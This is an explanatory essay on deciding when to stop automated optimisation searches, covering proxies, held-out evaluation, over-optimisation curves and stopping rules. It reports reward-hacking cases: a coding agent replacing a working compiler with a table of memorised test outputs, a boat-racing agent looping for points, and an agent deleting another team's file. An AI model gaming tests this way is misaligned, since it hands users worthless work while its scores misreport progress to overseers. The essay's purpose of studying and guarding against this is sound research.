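# When to Stop Automated Optimisation: Performance, Robustness and Governance Criteria, and When to Repair the Proxy

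## What an automated search optimises, and what its users want

Automated optimisation uses a computer program to improve something by trial and error against a numerical score, whether that is a piece of code, a mathematical construction or the behaviour of a language model. Companies already depend on such searches. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that critical parts of Google's infrastructure run algorithms that the company's own coding agent optimised.

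The score that a search optimises is rarely what its users care about. For example, the score may come from a test suite when users want working software, or from a model of people's preferences when they want results that people actually prefer. A search can therefore keep raising its score after it has stopped producing anything useful, so somebody has to decide when to end it. That decision is difficult because the score may be unreliable by then, yet it is often the only measure available at every step.

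### The search loop

An automated search repeatedly proposes a candidate, scores it, and keeps or rejects it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes optimisation as a process that produces a sequence of candidates and tends to move towards higher-scoring ones. Under this description, a search need not reach the best possible score, and many do not.

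Best-of-n sampling, the simplest case, has a single round. A language model generates n answers to the same question, a scoring function grades them, and the system returns the answer with the highest grade. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used values of n up to 60,000.

Evolutionary code search runs for many rounds, each building on the programs kept from the round before. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent, a large language model edits some of the better programs found so far. An evaluator, typically code that the user supplies, then runs and scores each new program, and the model edits the high scorers in the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, matching the best known solutions to most of them and improving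 on several. A simpler setup needs only an agent with one file it may change, one metric to improve and a time limit for each experiment. Fortune (2026) reports that the analyst Janakiram MSV named this "the Karpathy Loop", after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose autoresearch project works this way.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the candidate is a policy, a rule, usually a neural network, that determines how a system acts or answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used RL to train a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. Fixed rules scored the answers by checking that mathematical results were correct and that code passed test cases. The training algorithm then made the model more likely to give answers that scored above the average for their question, and less likely to give the others. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025)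 reports 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

These methods overlap. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests a procedure that draws four answers per question, keeps only the highest-scoring one, trains the model on the answers kept and repeats. This is close to best-of-n sampling with a training step added. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the procedure averaged 52.3% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.5% for PPO, a standard RL algorithm, and 56.3% for GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper with experiments run on the evolutionary search system AlphaEvolve, treats that system as an RL environment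 in which the state is a program, the actions are edits and the reward is the user's score. All of these methods depend on the scoring step, so a flaw there can lead any of them to select the wrong results.

### Target, proxy and exploit

The *target* is what the users of a search want. It is usually too vague to measure at every step, or measuring it that often would take too many resources. The *proxy* is the measurable score that the search optimises instead. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) makes the same distinction in its formal description of research agents, between a "true quality" that nobody can compute in practice and an evaluator that the system optimises.

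*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an RL agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the course quickly, but the game awarded points for hitting markers along the route, and they assumed that points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three markers each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

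The circling boat is an *exploit*, a candidate or behaviour that raises the proxy through a flaw in it, without a matching gain on the target. Many researchers call this a "reward hack". AlphaEvolve's users have also encountered exploits. Georgiev and colleagues mention a "leaky verifier" that checked a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at separate points. A function can pass such a check and still be negative between those points.

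Researchers define reward hacking differently. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines it broadly as using shortcuts that meet the formal requirements of a task while violating its intended objective. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) has a stricter definition, which requires the optimised policy to do worse on the true reward than a base policy chosen for comparison. Suppose that an agent repairs most of a faulty program but also memorises the answers to a few tests. The program is better than it was, so only the broad definition applies. The broad definition is more useful for deciding when to stop, because waiting until the result is worse than the starting point means stopping too late.

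Skalse and colleagues define the underlying flaw precisely. A proxy is "hackable" if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the target. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values those two rooms at 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, no such reversal arises, so an incomplete proxy is not always hackable. But Skalse and colleagues also proved that once policies may act at random, a reversal exists for every proxy except a constant one or one that ranks all policies exactly as the target does. Most usable proxies therefore contain a flaw, and the practical question is whether the search will find it.

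The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Skalse and colleagues attribute to 1975 work by the British economist Goodhart. Gao and colleagues quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Here "target" means what people aim at, so it corresponds to the proxy.) The law also applies to human institutions. Some universities, for example, have rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective and improve their rankings. One consequence for automated search is that performance on the intended target can rise with the proxy for a while and then fall.

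### Optimisation pressure, held-out evaluation and the gap

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the search has optimised the proxy. The simplest measures are counts of candidates, rounds or training steps. For language models, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the policy maximises the proxy while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays below a limit K.

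For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. This gives about 1.8 units for sixteen answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand, so the last sixtyfold increase adds only about four units. Gao and colleagues found that RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for both the early gains and the later losses, and they advised against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A KL limit is meaningful only for the method used to calibrate it.

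People check the proxy with a *held-out evaluation*, a measurement that the search never has access to or uses to select candidates. The *gap* is the score on the visible proxy minus the score on the held-out evaluation. A program that passed 95% of its visible tests and 70% of the held-out ones would have a gap of 25 percentage points.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this definition to coding agents on 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and visible tests, and refines its code over a fixed number of steps. The visible tests cover one feature at a time, such as a single database command. The hidden tests combine those features, for example in a query that joins two tables, then groups and filters the result. The specification requires such combinations,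 so a program that meets it should pass both sets. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was actually a table of memorised test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking, including cases in which an agent built features that work separately but fail to share information. Some of these cases are better described as incomplete engineering, although the user still ends up with a defective program. A gap of zero does not rule out reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, records three cases in which the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4, passed both the visible and the held-out tests with a heuristic that did not solve the problem in general. The test cases for that problem were poorly distributed, and the held-out tests had the same weakness as the visible ones. A held-out evaluation is still a proxy for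 the target, but it has the advantage that the search has not optimised against it.

### Four reasons to stop

A search may end because the result is good enough, progress has stopped, the budget has run out, or its users can no longer trust the score.

A result is good enough when it reaches the level its users set for their purpose. In mathematics, that level is often the best published bound. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve repeatedly on an inequality about functions and found that a cheap language model could beat the published bound for a few dollars. A user who only wants a new record could stop there, even if a longer run would improve the bound.

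Akhbari gives a stalled score and an exhausted budget as typical stopping conditions for a research agent. Progress has ended when the score stalls, or when any remaining rises are only luck. The budget may be set in money, hours or rounds. Both conditions are convenient because software can check them without any judgement about the target, but for the same reason neither will detect an exploit that is still raising the score.

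Loss of trust in the score is a separate reason to stop optimising. The second RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek-AI used rewards from a model of human preferences only in the final 400. It explained that more steps with this signal could lead to reward hacking. For reasoning tasks, it avoided learned reward models altogether, partly because retraining them would have taken substantial computing power.

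These situations can look alike on a chart of the score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, uses the heading "meaningless progress" for both programs that return an unexpected type of value to trick the evaluation function and runs in which the score creeps upward by chance. The two call for different decisions about stopping, because a creeping run has merely stopped making progress, while an exploit makes the score itself unreliable. An exploit can also look like a sufficient result. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, the mathematicians used AlphaEvolve's visual display to detect apparently perfect scores that came from a weak test suite or a defect in the scoring.

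Loss of trust in the score is the only reason for stopping that calls for *proxy repair*, which means changing the score, the tests or the environment so that a known exploit no longer raises the score. If a trustworthy score stalls, users can accept the best candidate or try another search method, and if the money runs out, they can accept the best candidate or find more money. In either case, the same score can guide the next run. If an exploit has separated the score from the target, a larger budget or a stronger search will tend to produce more of the exploit. Distrust takes precedence when several reasons apply at once, because users need a sound score to judge whether the result is good enough or progress has ended.

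### An invented example

The following case is invented, with round numbers for easy arithmetic. A company has a program that reads raw customer records, removes errors and duplicates, and writes a clean table. The company asks an AI agent to rewrite the program. In each round, the agent edits the code, runs 200 visible tests and keeps the new version if it passes more of them than the best version so far. The budget is 40 rounds.

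The agent doesn't see another 200 tests or their results. The company's engineers score these tests only at *gates*, which are scheduled points where people compare the evidence with criteria and decide whether to advance the result, hold it, or revise the proxy or the search.

The target is correct output on the records the company receives every day. The proxy is the share of visible tests the program passes, and the number of rounds measures optimisation pressure. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate, and a single test in either set changes it by half a percentage point. An exploit might be a few lines of code that recognise a test file and return the expected table without processing anything. Between gates, the engineers see only the visible pass rate.

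## Why true performance can rise and then fall as the score improves

When the visible pass rate rises, the program has usually improved too, but by less than the rate suggests. Every score contains some error, so a search that keeps the highest scorers also keeps candidates that scored well by luck. This wastes effort but doesn't make the results worse. True performance falls only when the score has a more serious flaw, such as rare but very large errors, or a connection with the target that does not hold for unfamiliar candidates.

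### Selection on a noisy score

Suppose each candidate's proxy score is its target value plus an independent error, and the target value and error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy score then has a variance of 2, half from each, so on average half of any high score comes from the target value. For example, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected target value of 2.

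On average, the best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy's standard deviation is √2, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected proxy score of 3.55 and an expected target value of 1.77. With 10,000 candidates, the expected proxy score rises to 5.45 and the expected target value to 2.72, a gain in the target of only 0.95 from searching a hundred times as many candidates.

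Gao and colleagues prove that, when errors are normally distributed, the share of a proxy gain that is real equals the variance of the target divided by the combined variance of target and error. If the target had a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 3, only a quarter of the gain would be real. This share is always positive, so under these assumptions the target keeps rising with the proxy. But the target fell in their experiments, so they concluded that ordinary noise could not be the whole explanation.

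In this example, the target's shortfall relative to the proxy also grows from 1.77 to 2.72 while the target is still improving. A widening gap between visible and held-out scores is a reason to trust the visible score less, but it does not prove that further search is harmful.

### Rare but very large errors

Now suppose the proxy matches the target exactly, except that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a scoring bug worth 10 extra points, whatever its quality. A small search will rarely include such a candidate, but a search over 1,000 candidates includes at least one about 63% of the time, and the winner is then usually of ordinary quality. The table gives the winner's expected target value under both kinds of error.

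| Candidates | Normal error | Rare scoring bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.50 |

The bug does little damage at first, then cancels much of the gain. True performance recovers slightly at 10,000 because about ten candidates now trigger the bug, and the search picks the best of them.

If the errors have no upper limit, true performance may never recover. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for financial returns. When such an error is independent of the target, and the target has a sufficiently lighter tail, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error. The paper proves that under these conditions, as the required score rises, the expected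 target value of the candidates that reach it returns to the average for all candidates, so the search does no better than picking at random. It also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has no upper limit, the expected target value grows without limit.

Limiting the KL divergence from the starting policy does not remove the problem. Suppose the proxy's error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x above 1. A policy that shifts 1% of its probability to outcomes with errors above 1,000 raises its average score by about 20 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Shifting only one part in 100,000 to errors above a million raises the average by the same amount, at a KL divergence of about 0.00015. A policy can therefore stay very close to its starting point and get a very high proxy score with no gain on the target. Kwa and colleagues proved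 that such policies exist whenever the starting policy's rewards have a heavy tail. They did not show that training would find them, and thought it more likely that the KL divergence would grow during training.

They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model, then used an optimisation method to search for strings with unusually high rewards. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, although one was ambiguous. Using the best string they found in 1% of outputs would have required more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These two models showed little sign of the extreme case, though a better search might still find it. An automated test suite could behave quite differently, since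 a single trick may be enough to get the maximum score.

### Scores that fail on unfamiliar candidates

This doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw performance fall with small reward models whose errors were probably light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depended on the target value. In their example, the target value has a normal distribution with variance 1. Candidates with target values between −1 and 1 receive an error with variance 4, and the proxy scores all others exactly. The error averages zero at every target value, but a score of 8 is far more likely to come from a candidate in that range with a large positive error than from one whose true value is 8. As the required score rises, the expected target value falls back towards zero.

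Dependence between error and quality also explains how a search can end up below its starting point. If the error is independent of quality, a good candidate is at least as likely to win as a bad one, so the winner cannot be worse on average than a random candidate. The winner can be worse than that only if large errors tend to come with low quality, as they do when memorised answers replace a program's general solution.

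Gao and colleagues blamed most of the decline on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the reward model learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer makes them better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the same explanation: strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

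An experiment with a modified score supports this explanation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that with ordinary best-of-n sampling, performance rises and then falls as n grows. The researchers trained a second model to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. They treated an answer as unfamiliar when the second model predicted its features poorly, and subtracted a penalty from that answer's score. With this penalty, performance kept improving as n increased. If the decline had come from ordinary noise on familiar answers, a penalty for unfamiliarity should have made little difference.

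Theorists disagree about how much dependence between the target and the error matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the usual assumption of independence and found that dependence did not change the nature of the effect when both target and error had light tails. The example from Kwa and colleagues suggests that this holds only for some forms of dependence. Theorists agree more about heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which a heavy-tailed error causes over-optimisation, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the target's.

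### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and check the result with the gold model.

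They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The square root is convenient because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Shifting a normal distribution by one standard deviation gives a KL divergence of 0.5, and shifting it by two gives 2, so d doubles when the shift doubles. If R is the gain in the gold score, the fitted curves are

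- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, α measures how quickly the target improves at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's failures reduce that improvement later.

True performance peaks where the slope of the gain is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β times that distance. The gain returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

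This example uses α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can convert each distance into a number of samples, n.

| d | KL divergence | Samples (n) | Gain on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

With these coefficients, 22,000 samples produce no better result than six. But the peak is broad, so a user who drew 1,000 samples instead of 150 would still get about 95% of the best possible gain. Overshooting loses little here because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The stopping point matters more in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaked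 after 1,000 steps would then lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and found that the curve still predicted the gold score. The last row of the table lies far beyond that range. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of a run. The researchers also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

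Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for larger and smaller policies. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

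Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh data at regular intervals. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances from each round add together, k equal rounds move the reinforcement learning peak k times further out and make it k times higher. This is a strong argument for renewing a proxy, but it rests on assumptions they did not test.

These results come from GPT-3-era models. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

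### Later evidence on the curves

The rise and fall has appeared in other settings, but the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well.

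*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to find the peak without assuming one of these curves. Under the conditions of its theorem, expected true reward has at most one peak as best-of-n or a related sampling method becomes more aggressive. A user can therefore calibrate the method once, by finding the point where optimising the proxy further stops increasing expected true reward. This requires measuring both the proxy score and the true reward for a sample of answers.

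*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats log n − (n − 1)/n as an upper bound on the KL divergence that results from choosing the best of n samples. If many of the sampled answers are identical, for example, the policy moves less than the formula suggests.

Aouad and colleagues examined how the best stopping point depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the target values of possible answers have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

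σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The second term has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The most that optimisation can do is find the best relevant answer among those compared, and the best of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

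They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels were free of noise, the predicted growth explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest gain for each proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. In practice, the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is close to 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles the KL divergence that the data can support and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. A developer can use this rule before a run begins, although p is hard to know.

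Robots show a similar pattern. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, with a verifier that scores several candidate actions. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. The paper also tested choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, instead of always taking the top one. This brought only a modest improvement, because with 75 candidates no single degree of randomness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations across all the types of scoring error tested.

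### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that stops a search before the target can fall, for problems with a finite number of states and actions. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. Multiplying each of these frequencies by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected reward. Geometrically, each policy is a point, each reward function is a direction, and the possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces.

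The disagreement between proxy and target is then the angle θ between their directions, after removing differences that no policy could affect. If the angle is zero, the two rank all policies identically. If it is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the target. But the search eventually reaches a face of the shape and has to turn along it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the target.

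Imagine a map on which the proxy rises fastest to the east and the target rises fastest 60 degrees north of east. Each kilometre walked east raises the proxy by 1 and the target by 0.5. If a wall then turns the path 45 degrees towards the south, the proxy still rises by 0.71 per kilometre, but the target falls by 0.26 because the path is now 105 degrees away from the direction in which the target rises fastest. If the wall instead turns the path 45 degrees towards the north, the proxy rises at the same 0.71 per kilometre and the target rises by 0.97. Someone who sees only the proxy cannot distinguish the two turns.

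The target can start to fall once the path has turned more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction. At that point, the proxy is rising at sin θ times its maximum rate. The rule is therefore to stop at the first step where

(increase in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (maximum rate of increase)

If the angle θ is 60 degrees, the search stops when the proxy's rate of improvement falls below 87% of its maximum, so it stops at either wall. If θ is 10 degrees, the search continues until the rate falls below 17%. Karwowski and colleagues proved that if the rate of improvement declines steadily, this stopping point gives the best worst-case result along the search path, over all targets of a given size within θ.

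They tested the theory in small artificial environments, including grids, random networks of up to 512 states and branching trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to create proxies at different distances from the target. The target reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often performance falls in real searches. The experiments show that the effect can occur without a neural network or a learned reward model, and that optimising a flawed proxy often doesn't cause it.

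### Two objections to the rule

One objection is that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. Suppose a video game's proxy rewards a character for moving right, and the first obstacle is a pit. Early training makes the character more likely to reach the pit, so it also improves performance on a very different target, falling into the pit. If the rule had to protect every target that early training improves, it would stop training before the character learned to jump.

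The bound on the angle addresses this objection because it excludes targets that differ too much from the proxy. In the experiments, the rule prevented the decline every time but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

Karwowski and colleagues concede that stopping a search by their rule may lose true reward. When the rule stops a search, almost certainly only one of the possible targets would fall if the search continued, and most would still rise. They therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. The potential loss may not be justified for a data-cleaning program that engineers can test again and roll back. The case for stopping is stronger if a bad result would be hard to reverse.

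A second objection is that the rule needs a bound on the disagreement between proxy and target, which nobody can observe directly. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from a costly measurement of the target such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too high, the search stops earlier than necessary. If it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case performance may fall as far as it would without the rule.

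This objection is harder to answer because people usually estimate agreement from behaviour they have already seen, and an exploit is often behaviour that nobody has seen. In the boat race, points and progress would have agreed well over ordinary laps, so a sample of those laps would have suggested a small angle. They disagreed in the lagoon. The theorem's angle covers every state and action, including those in the lagoon, so estimating it properly would require already knowing about the flaw. The rule also requires the frequencies of all actions in all states. In large problems, these take a lot of resources to estimate, and the estimates are noisy.

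For a language model or a coding agent, the theorem is therefore more useful for warning of a decline in true performance than for measuring one. The risk of a decline rises when each extra point of score requires a larger change in behaviour than the last. Checking that risk requires some measurement of true performance.

### Why a combined score has several turning points

Many proxies combine several scores, such as the share of tests a program passes and its speed. Each component can stop being a useful guide at a different point. Suppose two components contribute d(1 − 0.25d) and d(1 − 0.1d) to the target, the same form as the best-of-n curve. The first peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1, and the second at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5. If both must stop at the same d, the best choice is d = 2.86, where the total gain is also 2.86. Stopping each at its own peak would give a total of 3.5, so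 the shared stopping point loses almost a fifth of the possible gain.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. The reward had two components. One measured how closely the model's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether both replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. To measure true performance, the researchers used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human ratings. When they optimised either component alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the component's value at the turning point its "proxy point".

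The turning points also affected each other. When the researchers fitted a surface to the results for both components, its highest point differed from the turning points found for each component separately. The components were correlated, so raising one tended to change the other. Finding each turning point on its own can therefore miss the best combination.

Instead of stopping training at a single point, Moskovitz and colleagues adjust the weight of each component during training, so that each score reaches its proxy point without going far beyond it. One version locates these points by fitting a surface to several complete runs, and another takes less compute by searching for them within a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested this approach more cautiously with a single reward model. It repeated the training several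 times, compared each run with a gold model, and used the lowest turning point. All of these procedures depend on periodic measurements of the target or a trusted substitute. Moskovitz and colleagues also mention the simpler option of collecting fresh human ratings throughout training and stopping when they decline. They note that this is expensive, and that early stopping is a problem for combined scores because the components stop being useful at different values.

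## Why longer search can produce more elaborate exploits

Over-optimisation curves show how much true performance a search gains or loses, but not what its winning candidates look like. If the data-cleaning program's hidden pass rate falls, the program may simply have become too specialised for the visible tests. It may also contain several hundred lines of code that recognise test files and return stored tables, in which case much of its apparent progress was not real.

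A common worry is that longer search makes exploits more elaborate as well as more frequent. If so, exploits will be harder to find when engineers check a result late than when they check early. The claim about elaborateness is plausible, but most of the evidence concerns how frequent exploits are.

### Frequency, harm and sophistication

*Frequency* is the share of runs or candidates that contain an exploit. *Harm* is what users lose when an exploit gets through, for example because a program lacks functions or something outside the task is damaged. *Exploit sophistication* is how elaborate an exploit is, judged by how many steps it takes, how much it depends on how the evaluator works, and how well it survives ordinary checks.

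A crude exploit can do serious harm. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. An exploit can also be closely tailored to the evaluator and do little damage. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that found a scoring file in its working environment and added unrelated text-processing code to its answer because the file checked for it.

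A model that hacks its reward less often can also do more harm. The SpecBench paper by Zhao and colleagues includes an earlier study in which three language models rewrote GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The only measure visible to the models was each kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden measure was the speed of a complete training run that used the kernel. The researchers recorded reward hacking when the kernel became faster but the training run did not. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate of reward hacking, 70.5%, but the largest average difference between visible and hidden gains, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, 84.0%, and the smallest difference.

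The claim is that, for a fixed proxy and search method, exploits that appear late in a search are on average more elaborate than those that appear early. To test it, researchers would have to compare exploits from different points in the same search. A rising share of exploits would not be enough to support it, since a search could find the same simple trick more often.

In a related study from 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that more capable RL agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones. That result concerns the strength of the optimiser rather than the length of the search discussed here.

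The argument has four premises. The search space contains exploits, the score does not distinguish their gains from real improvements, real improvements and crude exploits run out before elaborate exploits do, and the search keeps and builds on changes that raise the score.

### Whether the search space contains exploits

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every usable proxy has a flaw in principle, and real scoring systems have turned out to have flaws too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sorted past cases of reward hacking in agent benchmarks into eight recurring types of flaw, which they turned into a checklist for benchmark designers. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four games, each with a different kind of loophole, to test whether models trained with RL would find such flaws. The models often learned to exploit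 the loopholes without being told to.

Larger tasks probably contain more exploits because their tests cover less of the program. In SpecBench, the shorter tasks have 53 visible tests each and reference programs averaging 5,100 lines. The longest tasks have 54 visible tests, but their reference programs average 45,600 lines, so the number of tests per thousand lines falls from about ten to just over one. The number of possible interactions between parts of a program also grows much faster than the number of parts.

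Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the length of the reference program. The gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Program length explained only about a fifth of the variation, because some small tasks involve difficult interactions and some large ones divide into separate parts.

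This result concerns longer tasks, although people sometimes cite it as evidence about longer search. An agent could work for 100 rounds on a short program or five on a long one. The result also measures how much of the specification the finished program fails to meet, which is a form of harm but doesn't show how elaborate the exploits are.

### Whether the score can tell exploits from honest gains

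If a search selects only on the proxy, a point gained through an exploit counts the same as one gained through honest work. SpecBench reports an example in which the coding agent Codex produced a "compiler" that memorised test outputs. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table, and wrote code that identified each test and returned the stored output. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

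Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The run used AIDE, a search method that grows a tree of programs and develops the most promising ones. AIDE selected the table over the compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Without the hidden tests, the user would have received a worthless program instead of a partly working one.

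This exploit also shows why sophistication needs more than one measure. It took several steps, but any new test program would expose it because it depended entirely on the visible tests. An exploit that failed only on rare inputs could be much simpler and go undetected for longer.

Changing the search method does not reliably reduce the gap. Zhao and colleagues compared AIDE with a simple chain of revisions and with autoresearch, which follows one chain but remembers its best program. With Claude Code as the agent, the gap was about 43 to 48 points under all three methods. Codex had its largest gap under autoresearch, while OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest under AIDE.

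Human supervision helps more, but it cannot make up for missing tests. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision, with a suite of more than 900 test programs used during development. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for unsupervised AIDE runs on the same task. Almost all of the compiler's gap came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. The development suite did not test for this, so the development process had no signal to improve it.

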